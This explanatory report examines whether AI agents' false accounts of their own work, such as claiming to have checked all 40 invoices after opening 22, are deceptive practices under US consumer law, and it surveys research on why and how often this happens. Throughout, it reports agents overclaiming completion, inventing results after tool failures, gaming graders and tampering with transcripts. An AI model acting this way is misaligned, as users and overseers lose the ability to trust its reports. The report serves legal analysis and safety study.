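# When an AI system misreports its own actions: liability for unfair or deceptive practices

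## What a false report of an AI's own actions is, and what consumer law prohibits

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps. The model produces text, including requests (tool calls) to open a file, run a search or test a piece of code. The software around the model (the harness) performs each request and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message to the user. The messages, requests and results together make up the transcript. A user who reads only the closing message has to trust its account of the work.

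An AI system's account of its own actions is sometimes false. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database and made up 4,000 user records, according to OODA Loop's *AI coding assistant lies, invents 4,000 fake users*. Its user, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, said it had also lied about unit tests, the small checks programmers run to see whether code works. A false action report is a statement of this kind, in which an AI system claims to have done something that the record of its actions shows it did not do. US federal law and a similar statute in every state prohibit unfair or deceptive practices in trade. Whether a false action report can be such a practice is a new question under both.

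Lemkin used the word "lied", which implies intent, and intent is hard to check in a machine. A workable definition leaves it out. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave agents sets of files to review and compared each final response with the tool calls behind it. They define overclaiming as asserting an action, or a level of completion, that evidence in the agent's own context contradicts. An agent that skips half the files but says it reviewed them all has overclaimed, even if it reaches the right answer by luck. The study measured completeness leniently, counting a file as touched once a single line unique to it had reached the model, whether the main agent or a helper agent had opened it. Even so, in more than half of the incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete.

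### The invoice example

In an invented example used throughout, a shop owner pays for an AI agent and asks it to check 40 supplier invoices for duplicates. The agent opens 22 of them and writes, "I checked all 40 invoices and found no duplicates." One of the 18 unopened invoices is a duplicate. Relying on the message, the owner pays it and loses $3,000.

The agent did find no duplicates, but its statement "I checked all 40" is false. Unless the agent checked all 40, the finding is useless to the owner. The statement is an overclaim, the kind of false action report that Smyth and colleagues measured, because it misstates how much work the agent did. Reporting a test that never ran would be a different kind of false action report.

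Small changes to the facts produce different problems. Suppose the agent opens all 40 invoices but misreads a date and so misses the duplicate. The owner still loses 3,000 dollars, but the agent's report of its work is true, and the fault is an ordinary factual error. Or suppose the agent tells the owner that a supplier charges a late fee that appears on none of the invoices. That is a hallucination, a false output about the source material. The owner could catch it by checking the invoices, but would have to check the transcript to catch a false claim that "I checked all 40."

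Sycophancy, the tendency of a model to say what the user seems to want to hear, is harder to distinguish from a false action report. If the owner had written "I'm sure there are no duplicates" and the agent had simply agreed, the agreement would be sycophantic but would not report any action. But sycophancy might also lead the agent to write "I checked all 40 invoices" when it had not. That would be a false action report caused by sycophancy, and the test would still be whether the transcript shows the check. Smyth and colleagues used prompts that expressed no opinion, so sycophantic agreement with a user's opinion cannot explain their results.

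A broken promise about future work is also different from a false report of past work. If the agent had written "I will check the other 18 tonight" and then done nothing, no entry in the transcript would have contradicted the sentence at the time. Landymore (2026), in *Landlord's AI Makes Rent Deal With Woman, Actual Landlord Breaks Deal*, reported a similar dispute in North Carolina. An apartment complex's AI assistant emailed a tenant, Laura Mack, that paying overdue rent on November 30 would work, and an eviction notice followed days later. Mack has gone to court to reverse the eviction. The dispute is about whether a landlord must honour what its software agreed to, and nobody alleges that the assistant misdescribed something it had already done.

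The agent might instead have written only "I found no duplicates," without mentioning the 18 invoices it had not opened. Smyth and colleagues call this an omission and count it as misleading, along with explicit overclaims. It is not strictly a false action report, because the agent claims no action that it did not take. But consumer law can also cover omissions, so the company could still be liable.

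### The two tests in Section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act (15 U.S.C. § 45) prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices in or affecting commerce". Deception and unfairness are separate grounds, and a case can succeed on either.

Congress left "deceptive" undefined in Section 5. The test in use comes from a letter that the FTC (1983), the Federal Trade Commission, sent to a committee chairman in the House of Representatives, in which it tried to draw the common principles out of decided cases. Two commissioners dissented, but the test has lasted, and the FTC (2016) restated it in much the same words. It has three parts:

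1. There must be "a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer".
2. The FTC judges the matter from the standpoint of "a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances".
3. The representation, omission or practice must be material, meaning "likely to affect the consumer's conduct or decision" about a product or service.

For the first part, the FTC has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive, not that it actually deceived anyone. The FTC defines a misrepresentation as "an express or implied statement contrary to fact". An omission is misleading when a company leaves out information that people need to avoid forming a false belief. The letter also lists practices that past cases had treated as deceptive, including "failure to perform promised services".

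A false statement can be material even if it affects only what a customer does after buying. The FTC's example was a 1982 complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting oil filters, which would matter to people who already owned the car. This helps the shop owner, who had paid for the agent before the false message arrived. The message affected the owner's choice whether to recheck the invoices before paying the supplier.

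On a first reading, "I checked all 40 invoices" fits the deception test fairly well, because it is express and false, and the owner acted on it. But the FTC drew its principles from cases about advertisements, labels, contracts and salespeople, where someone at the company chose or at least approved the words. No one at the company wrote the agent's sentence or saw it before the owner did. Most of the later argument depends on whether the sentence still counts as the company's representation, or as part of the company's practice.

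Congress added the test for unfairness to the statute itself in 1994, as subsection (n). The FTC may not declare a practice unfair unless it "causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers" that is "not reasonably avoidable by consumers themselves" and "not outweighed by countervailing benefits to consumers ...". The FTC may consider established public policy as evidence, but not as the primary basis for its decision. The FTC's earlier policy statement on unfairness contains the same three conditions.

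None of these conditions requires a false statement. In the invoice example, the injury is the 3,000 dollars, perhaps multiplied across many customers. The owner could have avoided it by opening the invoices, but was paying the agent to do that work. The injury must be weighed against whatever customers gain from cheap, fast and mostly accurate checking.

### Who can bring a case, and for whom

The FTC enforces Section 5. It can issue a complaint, hold a hearing and order a company to stop, and the company can challenge the order in a federal court of appeals. Some businesses, including banks, federal credit unions and airlines, are wholly or partly outside the FTC's authority. Private parties cannot sue under Section 5, so the shop owner could complain to the FTC but not bring the case.

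State law fills much of that gap. *Algorithmic UDAP* (Gillis, Stacy and colleagues, 2025) explains that all fifty states have statutes similar to the federal one on unfair or deceptive acts or practices (UDAP). The state attorney general can typically ask a court for an injunction and for money, and consumers can sue themselves. The statutes vary considerably in strength. For instance, twenty-one states exempt insurance companies, and Mississippi restricts consumers' right to sue so heavily that little of it remains.

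A shop owner is probably a consumer under Section 5. Many consumer laws cover only natural persons, or only purchases for personal or household use, but Mondaq's *The FTC Thinks B2B Customers Are Consumers* points out that Section 5 has no such limit. In *FTC v. IFC Credit Corp.* (2008), federal magistrate judge Jeffrey Cole held that small businesses, churches and charities that had leased telephone equipment were "consumers". A state statute with a household-use limit could still exclude the shop owner, so the choice of state is important in a private suit.

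The older remedies for a cheated buyer, according to *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026), are fraud, if the seller misled the buyer on purpose, and breach of contract, if the seller went back on the deal. Neither fits the invoice example well. A plaintiff in fraud must generally show that the defendant knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true, but here a piece of software made the statement. A contract claim depends on what the company promised, and its terms of service may promise very little about the accuracy of the agent's messages. Consumer law, rather than fraud, is the natural place to start because modern consumer statutes remove the need to prove fraudulent intent, according to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), and the deception test looks at the impression a statement makes on a reasonable person.

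### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, no court or agency appears to have ruled on whether a model's false report about its own work is an unfair or deceptive practice. The existing material addresses several related questions and varies widely in authority.

The FTC's recent AI actions have focused on what companies say about AI. Between late 2024 and May 2026, the agency brought or resolved more than a dozen AI-related actions, which Loeb & Loeb's *When AI Marketing Gets Ahead of AI Engineering* (2026) describes as false advertising cases under Section 5. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) reviews matters that fit this description. The FTC alleged that Workado overstated the accuracy of its tool for detecting AI-written text. It also alleged that three companies sold an advertising service that they said listened to conversations through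 smart devices, when they were actually reselling email lists. This last case partly resembles the invoice example, since customers paid for work that never took place, but the false claim was in marketing that people had written.

DiResta also describes a case that had the opposite outcome. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its own order against Rytr, a writing service whose users could generate fake customer reviews, because the mere possibility of misuse by customers was not a violation. A company that sells agents would no doubt cite Rytr, but the case is not a close match. The concern was that Rytr's customers might deceive other people, whereas in the invoice example the product's own output misleads the paying customer.

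In the best-known decision about a chatbot's false statement, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable after its chatbot told a grieving customer that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount later. According to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026), no such policy existed, and the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling does not bind American courts, and it concerned a false statement about the airline's rules, not about the chatbot's own actions.

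The Massachusetts Attorney General's 2024 *Attorney General Advisory on the Application of the Commonwealth's Consumer Protection* says that the state's UDAP law covers AI like any other product, and that misrepresenting an AI system's "reliability, manner of performance, safety, or condition" is unfair or deceptive. An AI system's false claim that it checked 40 invoices could misstate its manner of performance. But the advisory's examples of this kind of misrepresentation are all claims about a system, such as calling it fully automated when people do part of the work, rather than a system's own account of a task. At the federal level, the FTC took comments until July 31, 2026 on a draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026).

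Pending lawsuits allege deception by AI companies but have not yet set any precedent. California's attorney general has accused OpenAI of making deceptive claims about safety and developing models that could put the public at risk, as reported in KSBY's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026). The complaint in *Kahn v Anthropic PBC* (2026), a private class action, alleges that a subscription sold as giving twenty times the usage of a cheaper plan gave only six to eight times as much. In both suits, the alleged deception is in the company's own claims about its products.

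The rest is argument by analogy. Gillis and colleagues contend that some hallucinations plausibly meet the definition of deception, and that a notice such as "ChatGPT can make mistakes" may not protect the provider where people reasonably rely on the answer. If that is right about false statements of fact, the same reasoning should apply to an agent's false statements about its own work, since the company is far better placed than the customer to know what its agent did. No enforcer has yet tested the argument on either kind of statement.

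The invoice example leaves several questions open. Why would an agent write that it had checked 40 invoices when it had opened 22, and how often do agents do this? Did the company deceive the owner in its advertising, in the message itself, or in neither? Would a reasonable shop owner have believed the message, and did it change what the owner did? Does liability require that someone at the company knew such messages were false or meant them to mislead? If the deception claim fails, the practice may still be unfair. If one company trained the model and another sold the agent, which is liable for the message, and does free speech law or the immunity of online platforms protect it? How could the owner or an enforcer prove what the agent did, and what remedies could they get? The answers might differ for a shop in Dublin, Leeds or Sydney.

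## Why AI systems report actions they did not take

The agent in the invoice example may have written "I checked all 40 invoices" because of a bug in the software around the model, because some files came back blank, or because of a tendency the model acquired in training. The owner loses the same $3,000 in each case, but the cause could matter in law, since a court or agency may treat an accident differently from a design choice.

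### Faults in the harness

If the harness that runs a model's tool calls ends the task too early, the model's closing message can describe a result that no tool returned. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) traced many false reports to this fault. The study ran 13 models on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The models wrote plain text in a set format, with one line for an action, such as a weather lookup, and another for the final answer. The harness should have run the action and returned the result before the model wrote an answer. But it did not make the model stop after the action line, and it ended the task as soon as it found a final answer. A model that wrote both lines at once therefore gave the user a forecast without receiving any weather data.

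In one set of runs, 469 records from the proprietary models contained no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written the action and the final answer together, which is why the harness ran no tool. The answers were not necessarily false, since a model could have left a placeholder or said what it intended to do. An AI judge classed 272 of the 469 answers as fabricated. The share depended heavily on the model. The judge classed 28 of 30 answers as fabricated for GPT-4.1-mini, but only 29 of 120 for GPT-4o-mini.

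The interface had a large effect on how often one model called tools. Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model, called tools in 61% of its runs in this harness and in 93.5% under native function calling, where a model issues tool calls through a dedicated channel instead of as ordinary text. The simulated tools do not seem to have caused the problem. When Gurram gave four OpenAI models the same 80 tasks with simulated and then with real tools, the models gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% and 11.6% of runs, respectively.

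The models in this study are now old and the harness was crude, so the rates are weak evidence about current products. The fault also can't explain the overclaims that Smyth and colleagues measured, because the proprietary agents they tested ran in the companies' own software, such as Claude Code and Codex, with working tools.

### Tool failures with no error message

A tool can also run and return nothing useful. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) tested what models do next. They wrote 1,024 requests for facts that only a tool could supply, such as the balance of a fictional bank account. They forced the model to call the tool and made every call, including retries, return the same unusable response, so the only correct answer was to report the failure.

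Some responses carried an error status, for a server fault or a timeout. The rest had the status "ok", but the value was missing, redacted, garbled, out of date, cut off or in the wrong form. A second AI model then classified the answers, counting them as dishonest if they presented a value without a warning or declined to give one for an invented reason, such as a privacy policy.

Under an ordinary prompt telling it to rely on the tool, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to 14.10% of the 688 requests in the main results, all of which were clearly within the tool's stated purpose. The rate was zero when the tool's response carried an error status. When the status was "ok", the rate ranged from 3.5% for values that were cut off to 45.3% for redacted ones. In almost all the dishonest answers, the model either invented a value or presented the unusable content as the answer. Three other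 models showed the same general pattern. Because the tools were simulated, the results don't establish how often real tools fail this way.

Strictly, "the balance is $4,182.30" is a false statement about an account, but it also implies that the lookup returned that figure, and the tool's response shows that it did not. Similarly, suppose the shop owner's agent opened all 40 invoices, but 18 came back as blank pages marked "ok". "I checked all 40 invoices" would be false even though the agent had tried every file.

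The instructions that companies give their agents do little to prevent this. Sethi and colleagues examined the standard prompts of nine frameworks (ready-made software for building agents) and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. Of the three prompts they tested, CrewAI's had the worst result, 24.67%. It required a final answer most firmly, although its test procedure was also slightly different. The people who wrote these prompts left out an instruction for tool failures, but that is hardly a decision to deceive.

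A helper agent's report can cause a similar problem. If a main agent assigns 20 invoices to a helper and the helper falsely reports that it has finished, the main agent receives what looks like a success. As Smyth and colleagues note, Anthropic has acknowledged that its Opus 5 model can pass on such claims without verifying them.

### Training that rewards the appearance of success

A model can make a false report even when its harness works and no tool has silently failed. Developers improve models partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader, often another AI model, scores each attempt. Training then makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more frequent. If the grader is given only the model's final message, it cannot tell whether the model did the work it claims to have done, so a false report can score as well as a true one.

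Suppose the grader gives one point to a message that reports a complete check of the invoices, and half a point to one that admits a partial check. An agent that opens only 22 of the 40 invoices earns one point if it claims to have opened them all, the same as an agent that did, but half a point if it admits how many it opened. Training on these scores favours true and false claims of completion equally, and discourages admitting a partial check. If an agent opening all 40 sometimes runs out of allowed steps before writing a message, and scores zero, the false claim will earn more on average than actually checking them all.

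Smyth and colleagues suggest a possible explanation for their results. They argue that doing the work and reporting it go together on easy tasks, but that on long or tedious tasks the work takes much more effort while claiming to have done it still takes little. They did not test whether this difference in effort causes overclaiming.

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a test. The researchers trained small models to answer science questions, with an AI judge scoring each answer against a list of criteria. One version increasingly wrote that it had met the criteria instead of meeting them. When the task was to derive a formula in statistical physics, it wrote that the answer covered the full derivation and was at least 7,000 words long, and the judge gave it full marks. Another version, which wrote out the formulas, scored 0.648. After 600 training steps, a keyword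 search flagged such language in 75.2% of the first version's answers. When the same judge regraded the flagged answers with an instruction to give no credit for bare claims, the version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404.

The reward was probably not the only cause. The first version was initially trained to imitate answers from a larger model that had been told to maximise its score, and may have learned to make false claims from them. The second version learned from the larger model in a different way and was scored by the same judge, but its score barely fell in the regrading. These models also used no tools, so their false claims were about what the answer contained, not about a search or a test. Still, they show that a judge can keep rewarding claims of finished work that does not exist.

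OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes how the company produced a similar effect by training a model against a deliberately weak grader. The model's accuracy rose according to that grader but fell according to a stronger one. In a separate example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and the model labeled its 11-word opening sentence "(12)".

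A grader that reads only text can miss many failures, even when nobody has trained a model to score well with it. *Learning What to Change* (2026) reports that in tests of educational agents, a text-only judge gave top marks to 169 of 180 attempts, while only 92 passed a check of the records the agents were supposed to update.

Showing the grader the record of the work helps only if the grader gives it more weight than the agent's account. *OSReward* (2026), which evaluates automated judges of agents that operate computers, includes a case where the agent's narration outweighed the evidence on the screen, even though a command that the task required had never appeared in the terminal. Agents can also falsify the record. In 2026, OpenAI agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face while trying to game a security evaluation. Some expected the scorer to inspect their transcripts and tested ways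 to tamper with those transcripts. Smyth and colleagues cite findings by the evaluator METR that at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

The link between training and false action reports goes back at least to OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025, the research lab Transluce published an investigation of a pre-release version of o3. Smyth and colleagues cite the investigation as confirming that agents claim actions they never took. OpenAI later attributed o3's false claims to graders that had rewarded attempts for looking successful. In *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI wrote more generally that, to earn a high reward, "reasoning models may learn to lie about successfully completing a task". Because OpenAI is describing its own training, its account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess.

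Smyth and colleagues also describe another way the same behaviour could arise. If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did the work it reported, the grader would never have rewarded a false claim, but the training would not have taught the model to make its reports depend on the work either. False reports would appear only after release, when customers set longer tasks. This looks more like an accident than rewarding false claims does, because the developer would have had no false reports to notice during training. Whether either kind of trained tendency counts as a design choice in law depends on what the law requires a company to know or intend.

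Some false reports may arise because the model takes a shortcut when reading. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a mathematical proof with a planted error and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct, familiar form, approved the proof, and claimed to have checked the argument line by line. The researchers suggest, as an interpretation rather than an established mechanism, that the model recognised a standard argument and reconstructed it without checking what was on the page.

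### Sycophancy

Sycophancy comes from a related weakness in training. Developers train models partly on which answers people prefer, and OpenAI says that models can become overly agreeable when this signal is too strong. In April 2025 the company released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering, and soon withdrew the update. OpenAI says it then built new tests for sycophancy and trained models on examples that would normally lead to over-agreement. On prompts designed to draw out sycophantic replies, the rate of such replies fell from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. The company added that such changes can reduce user satisfaction, which gives developers some commercial reason to limit them.

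Sycophancy in this sense explains few of the false reports described above. A request for an account balance gives the model no view to agree with, and neither do the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues set. The term could be broadened to include telling customers that a task is done because they hope to hear it, but it would then be little more than another name for the reward for apparent success.

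A user's stated view could still make a false report more likely. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run the same task with and without a remark such as "I'm sure there are no duplicates" and compare the reports with the transcripts. The studies by Gurram, Sethi and colleagues, and Smyth and colleagues were not designed to do this. For now, it seems best to treat sycophancy as a possible contributor to false action reports rather than their main cause.

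### What a company can fix cheaply

A company that deploys an agent can deal with most harness faults without retraining the model. Gurram lists three repairs: using native function calling, making the model stop writing after each action, and rejecting any final answer that follows an action the harness has not run. Any one of these should remove much of the problem.

A short addition to the prompt can reduce dishonest answers after silent tool failures. Sethi and colleagues told the model to write a status line before each answer, either "OK" or "FAILED", and to choose "FAILED" whenever the tool had returned nothing usable. Dishonest answers fell from 14.10% to 0.87%. Telling the model to check the tool's response, without giving it a failure status to report, lowered the rate only to 4.51% or 6.54%, depending on the wording. The status line also helped when added to the three framework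 prompts, though less completely. With CrewAI's prompt, for example, the rate fell from 28.29% to 6.09% on held-out test topics. Ordinary software can read the line, so a deployer could use it to stop a doubtful answer before the customer sees it.

The tendency that comes from training is harder to remove, and a deployer that rents a model cannot retrain it. After o3, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. When OpenAI deleted the images from questions about images, o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for GPT-5. In conversations representative of ChatGPT use, the rate of what the company calls deception, a broader category than false action reports, fell from 4.8% for o3 to 2.1% for GPT-5.

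That is a real improvement, but the problem persisted in the GPT-5.6 models, which OpenAI released after this change. Smyth and colleagues found that these models claimed a complete review in 48.4% of the reviews they had left incomplete. One reason may be that the models could have completed those reviews. A model could learn to admit that it cannot do a task without learning to admit that it stopped halfway through one.

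OpenAI later proposed asking the model for a second output, a "confession", that reports how well it followed its instructions. A separate grader rewards the confession only for honesty, and the confession does not affect the main answer's score. Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and says it exposes bad behaviour but does not prevent it. The owner would benefit only if the company requested the confession and acted on it.

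A deployer may be able to keep some false reports from misleading customers even if the model still produces them. A harness could count the opened files from the tool results, as Smyth and colleagues did, and print "22 of 40 invoices opened" beneath the agent's message. This count would expose the overclaim in the invoice example, but a similar check would not expose a false claim to have checked a proof line by line, because the transcript records only that the model received the lines.

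## How often AI systems misreport their own work

Published rates of misreporting range from 0% to more than 90%, partly because they are percentages of different things. The best evidence so far comes from OverclaimBench, because the agents it tested could have finished every task with the tools they had. In this test, Smyth and colleagues measured how often agents overclaim by counting the files each agent opened, a check that would also expose the false message in the invoice example. Other researchers have deliberately blocked the task, reexamined the results of existing tests, or searched the logs of real work.

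### Long file reviews

OverclaimBench has five tasks for AI agents. Three involve software: auditing the security of a billing service (100 files), reviewing the set-up of a company's computing infrastructure (100 files), and deciding whether a payments service is ready for release (221 files). The other two are checking 240 mathematical proofs and planning a software team's next stretch of work from 519 documents. The prompts include a request for the agent to say how it scoped its review, and they put no pressure on it to cut corners. Each set of files is small enough for any of the proprietary models to hold at once, so lack of room can't explain why those models skipped files.

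Smyth and colleagues tested eight proprietary and four open-weight models. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three software tasks, which left 1,140 runs. In 774 of those runs (67.9%), the agent left at least one file unopened. The agent explicitly claimed a full review in 409 of these incomplete runs (52.8%), did not mention the gap in 213 (27.5%), and admitted it in only 152.

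Of all 1,140 runs, 35.9% ended in an explicit overclaim. This is the more relevant figure for a user who receives a report, because the user doesn't know whether the review behind it was complete.

Some agents claimed to have read far more than they had. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported that it had read all of them in full. In another, Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of 221 files and wrote that it had read every one, "not a sample". It missed a defect in one of the 46 files it hadn't opened. The researchers picked these runs because the false claim was obvious, so they are not typical. But agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as those that had read almost all of it.

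The study counts a file as opened even if a search happened to return only one distinctive line from it, which favours the agents. Of the runs that opened every file by this standard, 17.8% read less than half of the lines, and none of them counts as an overclaim. An agent that read only the supplier's name on each of the 40 invoices would meet this standard, so the study probably misses some false claims of careful reading.

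Software counted the files, and an AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged what the agent had claimed about its work. The model was given the agent's final message, any report the agent had saved, and a list of the files the agent had and hadn't opened. The researchers had the model judge each incomplete run eight times, and all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of the runs. Most disagreements were over whether the agent had overclaimed or merely failed to mention that its work was incomplete, so the combined figure for misleading reports, 80.4%, is more reliable than the separate figures for each. This consistency doesn't show that a human reader would have agreed with the model.

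Agents that overclaimed also did worse reviews than agents that opened every file. The researchers had planted one to four defects in each set of files. The overclaiming agents missed 58.2% of them, and the agents that opened every file missed 32.4%. Agents that admitted a gap did worst, missing 76.8%. Admitting a gap is therefore not evidence of careful work, but it does give the user a reason to check the files again.

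All the models produced misleading reports, but they misled in different ways. Among incomplete reviews, the share with a misleading report ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Grok-4.6 explicitly overclaimed in only 9.8% of its incomplete reviews, but in another 65.9% it did not disclose that the review was incomplete. A company whose agent behaves like Grok-4.6 would face claims about omissions more often than claims about false statements.

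The three GPT-5.6 models, which came after OpenAI's remedy for false claims, left 219 reviews incomplete and disclosed the gap in only 14. Of the reports on these reviews, 48.4% claimed a full review and most of the others did not mention the gap, so 93.6% were misleading. One report that omitted the gap, written by GPT-5.6 Terra, correctly stated that the agent had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but the agent had never opened 85 of them. The remedy may still have had some effect, since nobody has tested the same models without it.

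To test the effect of helper agents, Smyth and colleagues ran six of the models another 1,200 times, forbidding helpers in half of the runs and requiring them in the other half. With helpers, agents finished more reviews, and explicit overclaims fell from 34.5% to 16.3% of all runs. But when a review was still incomplete, the chance of a misleading report rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. A company could therefore truthfully cite the drop in overclaims as an improvement, while a critic could truthfully cite the higher rate among incomplete reviews as a decline.

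The researchers warn that none of these rates should be generalised to all work by agents. They made the sets of files large, and spread the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. On the other hand, a model may behave better when a task looks like a test than it would for a customer, which would make the measured rates too low. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

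### Tasks that the agent cannot finish

Researchers can also make a task impossible and see whether the agent admits it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models a total of 200 such tasks. In some, the file-reading tool was broken, and in others, the file didn't contain the answer, the agent had no tool for downloading a document it needed, or the document didn't exist.

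On average, the agents failed to report the problem in 62.5% of the tasks with a broken reading tool and in 76.4% of those where the file lacked the answer. These figures include agents that guessed without mentioning the failure, so they are not rates of false action reports. A closer measure is how often agents wrote a file themselves and passed it off as the real document. They did so in 45.0% of tasks where the document didn't exist and in 22.3% of tasks where it existed but they had no way to download it. The judge, GPT-5, treated an agent as honest if its reply or the file contained any hint that the content was made up.

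GPT-5, which was also tested, always disclosed the problem when the document didn't exist but hid the failure in 72.5% of the tasks with no download tool. Guo and colleagues think its good results probably reflect OpenAI's training against deception. If so, this is an earlier sign that the training works on some failures but not on others that look very similar.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) ran a simpler test on some newer models and several small ones. They gave each model a user's request and a tool result that plainly showed a failure, then looked only at the reply. Human annotators labelled 3,600 replies from six models. Under ordinary instructions, 22.8% of the replies claimed a success that hadn't happened. This fell to 9.3% when the instructions prohibited unsupported claims, and to 0.8% when the model had to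 fill in separate fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. The status line that Sethi and colleagues tested had a similar effect.

The 22.8% average depends on the mix of requests tested. A fifth of the 100 tasks used a neutral request, and the rest added pressure, such as urgency or a demand to hide the failure. In the first three models tested, the rate was 85.0% when the request forced a choice of answer and close to zero when the request was neutral. Zhu and colleagues also don't report a second round of labelling to check the first.

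Guo and colleagues found something similar when they stopped requiring answers in a set format. The share of tasks with an unreported failure fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, and two other models also improved markedly. Businesses often require a set format so that other software can read the answer. A customer could therefore get more false reports from such a product than from the same model in an ordinary chat, even without pressuring it.

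Pressure can also come from the agent's surroundings. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 477 simulated everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase or clearing out an inbox. During a task, an agent might encounter a notice that claimed authority over the task, a threat to its future use, a corrupted file or a limit on searches. An AI judge then compared what the agent told the user with the record of what it had seen and done.

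Among runs on which the judge reached a firm verdict, it found deception in 24.8% of those by Gemini 3.1 Pro, 15.0% of those by GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of those by Claude Opus 5. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its search allowance before deleting any email, then reported that it had deleted every qualifying message. Across all nine models, explicit false claims made up 343 of the 414 cases that the judge could classify by type. In most of the others, the model left out something the user needed to know.

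In another example, two agents had to forward a return label that turned out to be unreadable. One agent reported this. The other wrote its own "return label", emailed it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent received the higher score for completing the task, and a model trained on such scores could learn to make false reports.

The measured rate of misreporting can depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5 had no deceptive runs out of 472 in *AgentDecept*, but it explicitly overclaimed in 36 of 100 runs in OverclaimBench. Both results can be right, because a model can resist a misleading notice and still claim to have read files that it skipped. A company that published only the *AgentDecept* result would give customers a poor idea of what to expect from a long review.

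*AgentDecept* also includes GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, the most recent OpenAI model in any of these studies. The judge found deception in 1.7% of its runs, far below the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it reached no firm verdict on about 15% of GPT-6 Astra's attempts. This suggests progress, at least under this kind of pressure. Smyth and colleagues did not test GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear whether the model does as well when the task is merely long.

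### False claims of success in customer service

The previous studies set out to find false reports, whereas Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, looked for them in existing results from a public test called tau2-bench. Agents in this test handle simulated customers of an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Software then checks whether the database is in the right state. An agent might tell a customer that it has processed a $686 refund when the database contains no refund.

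The agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 runs. In 616 of these failures, the closing message claimed success. That is 35.6% of failures, which measures how often a failed agent claims to have succeeded, and 6.2% of all runs, which measures how often a customer gets a false claim of success.

Advani's measure does not exactly capture false action reports, because it compares the agent's message with the final state of the database rather than with the transcript. An agent that changed the wrong booking and accurately described the change could count as a false success. The 616 cases would also exclude an agent that reached the right result but misreported a check along the way.

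The rate also varied by setting. False claims of success made up 45% of the failures in the airline tasks and about the same share in the shop tasks, but only 3% in the telecoms tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. This may be because agents make fewer false claims when someone else can see the outcome, but the telecoms tasks also differed in other ways, and Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis.

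Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, the collection of simulated apps on which *AgentDecept* is also based. The agents recorded "success" or "fail" in a database, so nobody had to interpret their wording. They claimed success in 75.8% of 1,879 failed runs. The models were older, including GPT-4o, and the figure excludes 3,120 runs in which the agent stopped without recording anything. The rate was highest on the easiest tasks, at 88.2% of failures, and lowest on the hardest, at 70.1%. This is some evidence against the suggestion that agents make false claims mainly because hard tasks take more effort, though these agents may have failed the easy tasks because they gave up early.

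The study also shows why AI judges should be used with caution. Advani had five models read the runs and pick out the false successes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.64, because the judges tended to rate a run as successful when its closing message was confident. OverclaimBench largely avoids this problem by giving its judge a list of the files that the agent opened. *AgentDecept* relies more heavily on its judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, to connect each claim with the evidence. If that judge made the same mistake, the true rates of deception would be higher than the published ones.

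### Real coding sessions

All the figures so far come from tests. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real work. It covers 20,574 sessions in which software developers worked with agents such as Cursor and Claude Code. An AI model searched the sessions for points where a developer objected to something the agent had done. A second check removed almost half of the candidates, leaving 16,118 episodes. Human reviewers checked a sample of these and judged 93% of the sample to be genuine.

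Inaccurate self-reporting occurred in 22.58% of the episodes. Typically, the agent said that a test, an upload or a new feature had worked, and the developer replied that it hadn't. Some of these are false action reports, but others are probably honest mistakes by an agent that did the work and expected it to succeed.

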